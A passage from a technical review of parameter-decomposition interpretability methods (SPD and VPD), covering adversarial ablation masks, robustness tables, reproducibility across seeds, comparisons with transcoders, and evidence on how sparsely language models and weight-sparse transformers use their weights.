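For a single linear layer, one can work out exactly how much the requirement determines. On input x, the masked output is

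Σ_c m_c (v_c · x) u_c

If subcomponent c is idle, changing m_c must leave this sum unchanged, so (v_c · x) u_c must be zero. An idle subcomponent of a linear layer therefore reads nothing from the input, and it cannot produce an output that another subcomponent cancels.

Suppose the data consist of n linearly independent inputs x₁, …, x_n in an n-dimensional space, and W sends none of them to zero. Each input needs at least one subcomponent, so the sparsest possible decomposition uses exactly one per input. This decomposition is unique if no two of the outputs Wx_i are parallel. A subcomponent that served two inputs would make their outputs parallel, so each subcomponent serves a single input. Its read direction must then be perpendicular to all the other inputs, which leaves only one possible line. The output Wx_i determines the write direction and the size.

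For the two-by-two identity matrix with inputs along the axes, this argument gives the axis split. It also shows where uniqueness can fail. If the inputs are dense, no decomposition uses one part per input, and different splits can tie. If there are more than n inputs, and any n of them are linearly independent, the read direction for one input cannot be orthogonal to all the other inputs, so features in superposition need a nonlinearity to keep their parts separate. If two outputs are parallel, one subcomponent can replace two.

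### Merged circuits and the frequency penalty

In ping-pong superposition, the toy network with 64 circuits described earlier, circuits can merge because their outputs are parallel. One can split the network's matrix into 64 separate parts or into eight merged ones, each important whenever any of its eight circuits is. In both splits, the parts add up to the original weights, and ablating any combination of unimportant parts leaves the output unchanged. Both also use one part per input, because only one circuit is active at a time.

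Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in some of their decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activation pointed strongly along the read direction and the other when it pointed strongly the opposite way.

VPD breaks such ties with its frequency penalty. Let s_c be the sum of a subcomponent's importances over a batch of N tokens, each raised to the power p. If the importances are all 0 or 1, s_c is the number of tokens on which the subcomponent matters. The penalty is

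L_frequency = (1/N) Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c)

In the main experiment, each batch had 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or 32,768 tokens in total. If each of the 64 circuits were active on 512 of these tokens, the separate subcomponents would have a penalty of log₂(513), or about 9. Each merged subcomponent would be active on 4,096 tokens, for a penalty of log₂(4,097), or about 12. The ordinary importance penalty is 1 in both cases, so VPD's total is lower for the separate circuits.

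The logarithm can be justified in terms of description length. Storing a component with limited precision introduces a small rounding error, which does harm each time the network uses the component. If the harm per use grows with the square of the rounding error, a component used four times as often needs a rounding error half as large to keep the total harm the same, which takes one more bit per stored number. The number of bits per use therefore grows with the logarithm of how often the component is used. However, Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose this form largely through experiment.

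The weights and the ablation requirement do not always determine a single decomposition. Another penalty could favour the merged parts and still be consistent with the network's behaviour.

### Searching for the worst masks

The any-combination requirement also needs a test strong enough to detect violations. SPD draws its masks at random, and random masks can miss large errors made up of many small parts.

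For example, if both components of the cancelling pair are counted as idle and their masks are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average squared error is 25/6, or about 4.2, which is large enough for SPD to detect. If each component is divided into 100 equal pieces, which add or subtract 0.05 each, the random masks largely average out and the squared error falls to about 0.04. The worst case is as bad as before, because keeping all the positive pieces and deleting all the negative ones still changes the output by 5. With β₃ = 0.003, counting all 200 pieces as important would add 0.6 to SPD's loss, so the loss is lower if SPD wrongly counts them as idle.

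VPD therefore adds an adversary that chooses the values of r in the mask formula m = g + (1 − g)r. The adversary computes how the reconstruction error changes with each r, then moves each r in the direction that increases the error, keeping it between 0 and 1. Meanwhile, the decomposition is trained to reduce the error. A subcomponent with importance g = 1 always has a mask of 1, so the adversary can only change the masks of subcomponents that the decomposition treats as at least partly idle.

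Restarting this search from scratch at every training step would take a lot of compute, so VPD carries the adversary's choices over from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary could get stuck this way, so they evaluate the decomposition with fresh starting values and more updates.

VPD keeps SPD's random masks as well, because they stop training from stalling early on and prevent it from concentrating on the worst cases alone. The adversary can also remove or switch on each matrix's remainder Δ, which always has an importance of zero. Otherwise Δ, which can have a high rank, might hide a complicated computation. With the term that keeps Δ small, the full loss is

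L_VPD = ½ L_adversarial + ½ L_stochastic + β₃ L_importance + β₄ L_frequency + β₅ L_remainder

In the main experiment, β₃ was 0.0002 and β₄ was 0.0001. The exponent p in the two penalties on importance fell from 2 to 0.4 during training. A high exponent makes training easier, while a low one brings the penalty closer to a count of the important subcomponents.

A control run without the adversary confirmed that random masks had left a gap. The two decompositions differed most when the researchers set r close to zero, nearly removing all the idle parts at once. The one trained with the adversary reproduced the model's predictions much better there.

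For the language model's bracket prediction, adversarial masks captured the effect of removing subcomponents more accurately than a milder test that used the importances themselves as masks. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed a few attention-output subcomponents of the second layer from the original model, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. They then removed the same subcomponents from a reduced description of the prediction, which contained 158 subcomponents. The probability fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks but stayed at about 1 with the importances as masks, which wrongly implied that the removed subcomponents did not matter.

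### How robust the decomposition is

VPD's decomposition of the language model holds up only against a limited adversarial search. The table gives the divergence between the original model's predictions and the masked model's after different numbers of adversarial steps, where zero means the predictions are identical.

| Adversarial steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
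| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |
| All decomposed weight matrices set to zero | 67.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model therefore does much worse than uniform guessing, even though the adversary has changed only parts that VPD had classified as partly or wholly inactive.

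The failures come from particular mixtures of r values. If every r is 1, the masked network is the original model. If every r is 0, prediction loss rises from 2.71 to 2.99, which is far from a collapse. The adversary finds combinations between these extremes that keep some idle parts on and remove others. The any-combination requirement was meant to make such combinations harmless.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, however, because it would exclude decompositions they consider correct. In the theoretical constructions for circuits in superposition, each idle circuit adds a little noise. Suppose 1,000 idle circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random. Their total is typically about 0.3, which a later nonlinearity might remove. An adversary that deletes every circuit with a negative contribution leaves a total of about 5. The output is then wrong even if the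 decomposition has identified every circuit correctly.

The evaluation prevents the adversary from tailoring r to individual inputs by requiring one value for each subcomponent across the whole batch of 128 sequences. The noise from idle circuits changes sign from one input to the next, so a value that amplifies it on one input should reduce it on another, but a flaw in the decomposition itself would cause errors on many inputs.

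The researchers compare this to editing. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would ablate subcomponents that matter in biology texts, and the edited model should behave normally on other texts. Those ablations are unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated input by chance, and even if they did, the edited model would go wrong only on that input.

This is a good reason not to demand a divergence of zero, but it doesn't explain the results in the table, because the adversary there already had to use the same choices across the batch. An average divergence of 40 also requires serious damage on a large share of the tokens or extreme damage on some of them. However, the adversary controls one number for each of almost 39,000 subcomponents, which may let it exploit some of the noise in a single batch. A useful further test would be to apply the masks it finds on one batch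 to new text. If the masks caused the same damage there, noise tailored to the first batch could not be the cause.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much more robustness is achievable. They have no general rule for how much is enough, but suggest it depends on which ablations people will actually perform. By that standard, 320 steps of deliberate search may be far harsher than any practical edit. But they say it is unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough for researchers to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model.

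### Adding spare subcomponents

As a dictionary of activations grows, its broad latents tend to split into narrower ones, so the number of parts found depends partly on the dictionary's size. The any-combination requirement should prevent this splitting in the weights. Suppose a mechanism needs two subcomponents, and a decomposition replaces them with many narrow ones, each aligned with a different activation. On any input, only one of these counts as important and the rest count as idle. But the idle ones also respond to part of the activation, so switching some of them on produces an output that is too large and points in the wrong direction.

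Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by training VPD with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the number of subcomponents in their main run (19,456 to 155,648). They counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens. The number alive stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000 at every size. Sparsity and reconstruction were also roughly constant, so VPD did not keep the count low by becoming less accurate. The figure of about 10,000 for the main run comes from a different cut-off, based on average importance.

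They also trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders on the same model, each with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can write to several layers. For both kinds, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

VPD's constant count is more informative because the frequency penalty favors replacing a common subcomponent with several rarer ones. VPD also had spare capacity for such splits but did not make them. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including their toy models and a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

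The researchers also trace one known exception to a fault in SPD's clipping function. SPD sometimes split subcomponents spuriously when its importance penalty was too high. The clipping function allowed importances slightly below zero, which made negative masks possible. When the researchers prevented negative masks, most of the splitting disappeared.

A second test measured splitting by comparing write directions. A unit from a small decomposition matched a unit from a large one if their write directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the ordinary transcoders, 57.0% of the small dictionary's latents had more than one match in the large dictionary. In VPD, only 2.7% of the smallest run's subcomponents had more than one match in the largest run.

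This comparison favors VPD, because a unit with no match at all also counts as lacking multiple matches. The researchers note that VPD's write directions had low similarity across runs. The 2.7% therefore shows that the larger run seldom contains several near-copies of a subcomponent from the smaller run, but not that it contains even one. The constant count is better evidence against splitting. It suggests that the model largely determines how many parts VPD uses, though VPD may not use the same parts each time.

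### Different seeds, different parts

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five random seeds to test whether the network determines its decomposition. For each unit in one run, they found the highest cosine similarity with any unit in another run, then averaged these values. A score of 1 would mean that every unit had an exact counterpart.

| Units compared | Average best cosine similarity |
|---|---|
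| VPD subcomponents, as rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD subcomponents before training, as rank-one matrices | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained to match each layer's activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained to match activations | 0.61 |
| Transcoders trained to match the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained to match the final output | 0.35 |

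The score of 0.28 is well above the score before training but far from agreement. It is also a harsher measure than the others. The cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their write and read directions:

cos(u vᵀ, u′ v′ᵀ) = cos(u, u′) · cos(v, v′)

Two subcomponents whose directions each have a similarity of 0.5 therefore score only 0.25. The separate scores of 0.48 and 0.52 are easier to compare with the transcoders' scores. By these scores, VPD agrees across seeds slightly better than transcoders trained on the final output, but much less well than transcoders trained in the usual way.

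The parts may differ because the final output constrains a decomposition less than the activations of every layer do, although similar hidden activations evidently do not guarantee similar parts. VPD already reproduces the hidden activations fairly well. Its squared error on them was 0.41, compared with 0.33 when the researchers trained it to match them directly.

Some disagreement between runs would be harmless. Suppose the model contains a 50-dimensional identity map that it uses in full on every input. Any 50 perpendicular axes split the map equally well, so two runs could both find the whole map but split it along different axes. If the axes were random, the average best similarity between rank-one parts would be only about 0.13. Two runs can therefore get a low similarity score even when they have found exactly the same high-rank mechanism, much as different sparse autoencoders can find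 different latents in the same subspace.

If this explained most of the disagreement, grouping the subcomponents into components should remove it, because the 50 parts add up to the same matrix in both runs. Grouping raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32. The runs may have found different mechanisms, or the clustering, which the researchers did not tune carefully, may have failed to recover the right groups. The score is also an average, so a value near 0.3 could come from a minority of parts that recur exactly and a majority that do not recur, or from weak resemblance throughout.

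Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. They suggest that networks may have a space of optimal decompositions, all mechanistically faithful, and they consider faithfulness more important than agreement between seeds. This position is consistent, but it weakens the claim that parameter components are strong candidates for *the* mechanisms of a network. If several faithful decompositions exist, the network alone can determine only what they share.

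A narrower decomposition might be easier to reproduce. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), decompose only the part of a model that processes a chosen set of inputs. A single high-rank component handles all other data, so the method does not have to split the rest of the model. Extracting a submodel for CSS, the language for styling web pages, from a four-block transformer took about 7% of the computation that the published decomposition of the same model required. In a 12-block transformer, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on other inputs.

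Vigouroux and Sharkey describe the circuits they recover as reproducible. This would improve on the full decomposition if the individual parts are reproducible, and not just their combined behaviour. The edits support the weaker claim that the parts have separable effects. Targeting also makes the decomposition depend more on the researcher's choice of data. If the network always uses two mechanisms together on CSS, a decomposition targeted at CSS alone cannot separate them, even if the network uses only one of them on other text.

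### Other ways to divide the weights

Runs of the same method with different seeds share its assumptions, so they could all produce the same error. If methods with different criteria found the same parts, that would be stronger evidence that the parts belong to the network.

Some earlier methods learn a mask that keeps the weights or other architectural units needed for a task and deletes the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that these methods learn one mask for a whole set of inputs and use the mask itself as the ablation, so training never tests what happens when a deleted unit is partly present. They think such masks are very unlikely to survive adversarial ablation. These methods also keep or delete each unit whole, so they cannot divide one weight between two mechanisms that share it.

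Gradients offer another criterion, which Chrisman and colleagues used in 2025 to look for sparsely active circuits. A gradient gives the direction in parameter space that changes a loss fastest. One can look for a set of directions such that each input's gradient is a sum of only a few. In a linear layer with squared error, the gradient on input x with correct answer y is

(Wx − y) xᵀ

The gradient's read direction is the input x, so sparse inputs lead to sparse read directions, as they do in SPD and VPD. But its write direction is the current error, which may have little to do with what W writes. For example, if W is the two-by-two identity matrix and the input is (1, 0), an error in the second output gives a gradient on the weight from the first input to the second output, which is zero in W. Gradient directions therefore describe how the weights could change, and need not add up to the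 existing weights.

One could also use curvature, which measures how quickly the average loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If the same linear layer gives the correct outputs, adding a matrix M to its weights raises the loss, half the average squared error, by

½ E‖Mx‖²

where E stands for the average over inputs. For the two-by-two identity matrix with the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, this is ¼ of the sum of M's squared entries. It is exactly the same if the inputs lie along the two diagonals instead. The curvature is therefore equal in every direction for both datasets and favours no split, whereas SPD and VPD choose the axis split for the first dataset and the diagonal split for the second. In a linear layer, curvature depends only on averages of products of two input coordinates, and these averages can be identical for sparse and dense data.

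These small cases show that the criteria can disagree, but not how much they would differ in a language model, where nonlinearities also affect gradients and curvature. The VPD paper's comparisons are with transcoders, so they do not answer that question.

Even close agreement between seeds would not show that the parts reflect what the network learned. The uniqueness argument for a linear layer used the independence of the inputs and the directions of the outputs, but it did not require W to be trained. A random matrix would almost always meet the same conditions, and every seed could then recover the same parts. The score of 0.01 in the table does not address this, because it comes from an untrained decomposition of a trained model. The relevant control would be a fully trained decomposition of a model with random weights, like the control Heap and colleagues used for sparse autoencoders.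 If its parts were as sparse and reproducible as those of the trained model, the trained model's parts would reflect the inputs and the architecture more than anything the network had learned.

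## How sparsely language models use their weights

Researchers choose how rare the inputs to a toy model are, so toy models cannot show whether networks trained on text leave most of their mechanisms unused on any given input. Bushnaq and colleagues cite three older works to support the assumption that they do. Their decomposition of a 67-million-parameter language model tests this assumption more directly.

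### The older evidence

Veit and colleagues (2016) studied residual networks, image classifiers in which each layer adds its output to its input. Deleting one layer from a trained residual network hardly changed its accuracy, while deleting one from a network without these additions reduced accuracy to chance. But they deleted the same layer for every image, so the experiment cannot distinguish a layer that only some images need from one that other layers can compensate for. Dong and colleagues (2023) separated the output of attention networks into the contributions of different paths through the layers and found that short paths contributed most. This result is also only weak evidence about whether different inputs use different weights.

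*MoEfication* (Zhang et al., 2022) is closer to the premise because its choice of weights depends on the input. The method groups the neurons in a transformer's MLP sublayers by how often they are active together, then selects a few groups for each input. The models kept more than 95% of their performance on various tasks while using 10–30% of their MLP weights. However, the parts are groups of whole neurons, and the test requires only that task performance stay high when all the unselected groups are off. VPD requires that any mixture of full and partial ablations preserve the output.

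Sparsity also depends on the activation function. Many newer language models use functions smoother than ReLU that seldom output exactly zero, so researchers have to decide how small an activation must be to count as idle. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, one of several attempts to exploit sparse activations cited in *Bug or Feature²* (2026), sets the smallest activations to zero and reports little damage when 40–50% of activations are removed. Each zero makes one column of the next weight matrix irrelevant, so roughly half the weights remain in use. This is much weaker sparsity than MoEfication found, though a decomposition not tied to individual neurons might find fewer parts in use.

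### Two sentences in GPT-2

Christensen and Smith applied SPD to GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents, eight per layer, and describe this as a 99% reduction in size compared with the whole model.

That figure is weak evidence of how sparsely GPT-2 uses its weights, because the two sentences contain only about 15 tokens. A matrix that receives only 15 different activations never needs more than 15 rank-one parts to produce its outputs, even if its entries are random. The count also leaves out the uniform attention that remains when no query or key subcomponent is active, so Christensen and Smith decline to compare it with counts from pruning methods, which delete weights permanently.

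Using so little data can also produce a decomposition that doesn't reflect how GPT-2 works. Most of GPT-2 is irrelevant to two sentences, so training can build new mechanisms out of the unused parts. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf" directly into the output without reproducing how GPT-2 arrives at it. Christensen and Smith saw signs of this, with many active subcomponents in the last layer and very few elsewhere. They responded with a loss that replaces only a random selection of layers at a time, so that an invented mechanism cannot rely on the rest of the decomposition.

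Edits to the original model provide better evidence. In the first MLP sublayer, two subcomponents were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". For each subcomponent, Christensen and Smith removed the part of GPT-2's own matrix that maps its read direction to its write direction. The probability of the correct sport fell sharply for that athlete and changed little for the other. After the edit, the model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. These parts of the weights therefore matter on some inputs and not on others, as the premise requires. But this evidence covers only three subcomponents, and facts that a model would be expected to use rarely.

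### About 205 subcomponents per token

VPD decomposes all 24 weight matrices in Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model, using a large sample of ordinary text. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 are alive, meaning their average importance is above one millionth. On average, the model needs 205 of the live subcomponents, or 2.1%, at each token position.

| Layer | Subcomponents alive | Average number needed per position | Share of those alive |
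|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

The percentage depends on which subcomponents count as alive. The cut-off in the test of spare capacity left 6,500 to 7,000 alive, and the same 205 would be about 3% of those. Comparing the subcomponents in use with the size of the model avoids this problem. A subcomponent consists of 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so 205 of them contain between 315,000 and 787,000 numbers. The 24 matrices contain about 28 million weights, so writing down the subcomponents in use at one position takes 1% to 3% as many numbers as writing down the matrices.

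This is a large reduction, and the explanation that applied to GPT-2's two sentences doesn't apply here because the sample of text is far too varied. The count averages 8.5 subcomponents per matrix, drawn from the same set for all text.

The list of 205 is useful only with a rule for choosing which subcomponents belong on it at each position. VPD applies its rule with a transformer that can also read later positions. From the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give, this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to describe. It does not compute the model's predictions, and the ablation tests constrain its choices. Still, a short list at each position does not imply a short account of when the model uses each part.

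### The cost of leaving out the rest

Removing the other 98% of subcomponents makes the model's predictions worse, so they are not all idle. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the effect with cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The loss rises from 2.71 for the original model to 2.94 with only the subcomponents of nonzero importance. The typical value of p (the geometric mean) therefore falls from about 6.7% to 5.3%.

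To put such losses on a more meaningful scale, they report pretraining compute recovered. This is the share of its total training compute that the target model had used when its loss matched the reduced model's.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, whole | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with random masks on the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
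| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The model with only its important subcomponents predicts text about as well as the original did after 11.8% of its training. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly at the end, with the last 17.6% of the compute lowering it by only 0.01, so this figure does not mean that the reduced model has lost 88% of its abilities. The reduced model keeps 97% of the original's improvement over uniform guessing, which would give a loss of 10.8. But much of that improvement comes from simple regularities that a model learns early, such as which words are common, so the training comparison better shows what the reduced model has lost.

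Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other method with a published figure for this measure, a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents. It recovered 10% when its reconstructions replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4. VPD did about as well while decomposing every layer of a 67-million-parameter model. But the measure depends on the shape of a model's training curve, and the two models' curves may be very different.

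The table also shows that the parts VPD treats as idle together affect the model's predictions. The loss rises from 2.72 when they are whole to 2.84 when they are randomly masked and 2.94 when they are removed. Random interference between circuits is unlikely to explain this, since removing noise should not usually make predictions worse. More likely, many of these parts each contribute a little, but too little to outweigh VPD's penalty for counting them. If so, the model has a small set of strongly used parts at each position and a long tail of weakly used ones, and the figure of 205 depends on where VPD's penalty sets the cutoff.

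### Parts in constant use

Although the average is 2.1%, some of this model's subcomponents are important much more often. The query and key subcomponents behind previous-token attention are important on nearly every token. The second layer needs an average of 18.9 of its 848 alive subcomponents at each position, and about two of those 18.9 are for previous-token attention. Another key subcomponent in that layer, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, is important on 16% of tokens. In the fourth layer, one value subcomponent is important on more than 25% of tokens.

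The common subcomponents also take part in much of what the rarer ones do. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the vast majority of attention scores in the second layer seem to involve at least one of the two subcomponents that are almost always in use. For instance, the punctuation key and the constantly active query together direct attention to earlier sentence boundaries, but only when the text contains one. A computation can therefore be occasional even when one of its two subcomponents is constantly active, and a count of important subcomponents does not show this.

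A subcomponent may also respond strongly to an input without mattering there, so the strength of its response doesn't show whether it matters on that input. One query subcomponent in the second layer responds to most forms of "to be" and to similar verbs such as "seems". It is usually important after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem", but not after "she" or "they", because a query affects attention only if some earlier token has a matching key. This subcomponent interacts mainly with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one that responds mostly to "there". In "she is", neither key is present, so the query has little effect and VPD can ablate it.

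### One pronoun, six parts or 150

The number of subcomponents in use also depends on which ablations the output must be robust to. For the prediction "her" after "The princess lost", the short list had six subcomponents, and the list that had to be robust to adversarial masks had 150.

The six subcomponents form two short chains. In one, two in the first MLP sublayer respond to "princess", and two in the fourth layer's attention carry the information that she is female to the position of "lost". Ablating the last of these in the full model changes its top prediction to "his". The other chain consists of two subcomponents in the third MLP sublayer that respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. For "The prince lost", a similar search returns six subcomponents that favour "his". The model also predicts "his" when it runs the princess prompt with those six instead. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest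 that the model predicts the male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

Part of this account holds up when tested on the full model. But none of the six subcomponents belongs to a query or key matrix, so "lost" attends equally to every token it can see. This is enough on a three-word prompt, where "princess" gets a third of the attention, but its share would be tiny in a long document. The short list therefore leaves out how the model finds the relevant word. The longer list includes, at the position of "princess", a key subcomponent that is important on almost every token.

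Random masks do not reveal these omissions. When they are applied to everything outside the short list, the probability of "her" is 0.969, higher than under plain masking, whereas adversarial masks reduce it to nearly zero. The bracket-closing prompt shows the same pattern. With a list of 14 subcomponents, the model predicts the closing bracket under plain masking but fails completely under adversarial masks. A list that is more robust to adversarial masks has 158 subcomponents.

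Neither count for the pronoun is the number of subcomponents the model uses. The shorter list is incomplete. The longer list of 150 may be incomplete too, since adversarial masks still lower the probability of "her", but it may also include subcomponents that only help withstand ablations nobody would perform. Even 150 is small compared with the roughly 600 subcomponents needed at three average positions, but those 600 have to support every prediction in the text, not just one word.

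### Comparison with transcoders

The sparse use of weights would favor parameter decomposition more strongly if it gave shorter or more accurate descriptions than sparse activations do. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with ordinary and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLP sublayers at once and measuring the increase in loss.

Counting the units fairly is difficult because they differ in size. An ordinary transcoder latent has 1,536 numbers, 768 each for its read and write directions. VPD describes the two matrices of an MLP sublayer separately, so its smallest comparable unit is a pair of subcomponents with 7,680 numbers. A cross-layer latent is also larger than an ordinary one. The researchers therefore compared the methods by active units per matrix or module, active units per reconstructed sublayer output, and total active parameters. By all three counts, VPD had a smaller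 increase in loss at the same level of sparsity.

However, the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations, while VPD was trained to reproduce the model's final output, which is much closer to what the comparison measures. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's lead disappeared. With 16 active latents per layer, the best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

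The transcoders' advantage depended on testing them under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained on the original model's activations, others on activations that already contained errors from the transcoders before them, and a third group with only one sublayer replaced at a time.

| Training conditions | Increase in loss, same conditions | Increase in loss, other conditions |
|---|---|---|
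| Transcoders with original activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders with earlier errors included | as low as 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one sublayer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

A faithful copy of a sublayer should work about equally well in every row. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on the final output learn to compensate for one another's errors instead of learning what each sublayer does. Their conclusion is convincing for the transcoders they trained, but VPD also had an advantage here, because its random masks expose it to many mixtures of damaged and intact layers during training. Transcoders trained under a mixture of conditions would be a fairer comparison and might be less brittle. The results so far support the claim that VPD's description is more stable, but not that it is sparser for the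 same accuracy.

VPD's subcomponents are also not clearly easier to interpret than the units of transcoders. The researchers gave a language model several passages on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. This should be easier if the unit responds to a coherent category. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained on each layer's activations, and better than those trained on the final output. They reached that level only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, which drastically improves the scores but hardly affects the loss. Some subcomponents still have mixed roles. One of the six behind "her" responds to both female names and scientific writing.

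A good score on this test is weak evidence that the parts reflect what the model learned, since Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks can also be explainable. The ablations of the pronoun and bracket subcomponents are better evidence, because they changed the trained model's predictions in the expected way.

### Networks trained to have few weights

Researchers can also make a network sparse during training instead of looking for sparsity afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers with most of their weights forced to zero. In the model that later researchers examined, about 99% of the weights are zero, and the rest form compact circuits that people can understand.

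Parameter sparsity is different from weight sparsity. In a weight-sparse network, most individual weights are zero. Parameter sparsity means that each input needs only a few parts of the network, and those parts can consist entirely of nonzero weights. A network with very few nonzero weights could use all of them on every input, so it would be weight-sparse but not parameter-sparse.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) investigated which inputs each nonzero weight matters for. They set one weight in an MLP sublayer to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short program that checks nearby tokens. For one weight, the best rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

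They tested each rule by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If removing the weight altogether raises the loss from L₀ to L₁, and removing it only outside the rule gives a loss of L_rule, then

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

A recovery of 100% means that the weight matters only where the rule applies. The opposite test, which keeps the weight only where the rule does not apply, should recover almost nothing. A weight passed if its rule recovered at least 75% of the effect, the opposite test recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens. A rule that picked half the tokens at random would fail because it would recover only about 50%.

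A weight can pass the test only if most of its effect falls on a limited set of inputs, so the test measures whether a single weight's use depends on the input, as well as whether the weight has a simple description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim state in their summary that 12–31% of the weights in sparse transformers have such a description. The share depends on how strict the test is, so the table gives results for nonzero weights on one new sample of text and for a stricter test that requires a rule to hold reliably across ten samples.

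| Model | Weights set to zero | Pass on one new sample | Pass reliably on ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' model, trained on code | about 99% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | about 98% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | none | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | none | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they have the same architecture. Over six times as many weights pass the stricter test in the sparse one as in the other. The pass rates are probably too low for all four models, because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens and cannot express ideas like "this word refers to a person". One weight from a circuit that closes quotation marks failed badly when its rule could use only the current token, but passed when the rule could also use tokens up to eight positions back.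 A passing rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

At first sight, these results suggest that ordinary networks lack the sparsity that parameter decomposition assumes. If researchers have to force a network to be sparse before its weights have limited roles, perhaps the weights of other networks are in use all the time. The individual weights may well be. But that is compatible with sparse use of larger parts, because each weight in a dense matrix is a sum of contributions from many subcomponents:

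W_ij = Σ_c u_c,i v_c,j

A weight can matter whenever any subcomponent that contributes to it matters. Suppose 200 subcomponents contribute to a weight, and each is important on 2% of tokens, independently of the others. Then at least one of them is important on about 98% of tokens (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). The weight would seem to be in constant use, and no short rule could describe when it matters, even though on average only four of the 200 subcomponents are important on each token.

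The number of nonzero weights also depends on the coordinates in which one writes a matrix. A matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank one. If one rotates its input and output spaces by 45 degrees, it becomes

½[1 1; 1 1]

All four entries are now nonzero, but the matrix still has rank one and is inactive on just as many inputs as before. Forcing weights to zero aligns a network's mechanisms with individual neurons and weights, where researchers can find them without a decomposition. Nothing forces this alignment in an ordinary network, so dense weights are not evidence that it lacks separable mechanisms.

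Forcing weights to zero may still change which mechanisms a network learns. It leaves the network with less capacity, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write only that such models keep some of their ability to model language. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that small models kept high accuracy on a narrow range of tasks with 75% of their weights at zero. With a broader range of training tasks, average accuracy was lower at the same levels of sparsity. The zeroed weights may have caused this, but a broader range of tasks may also be harder to learn. If the zeroed weights were the cause, the readable circuits of a weight-sparse model would be a poor guide to how a dense model handles the same tasks.

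Weight-sparse networks show that training can produce weights with limited roles, but not how common such roles are in ordinary networks. VPD's decomposition is more relevant evidence about ordinary networks, though it comes from one small model. Researchers could test VPD by running it on a weight-sparse transformer and checking whether its subcomponents match the circuits they can already read. The surviving weights and their rules would give them a reference that doesn't depend on VPD's own losses.
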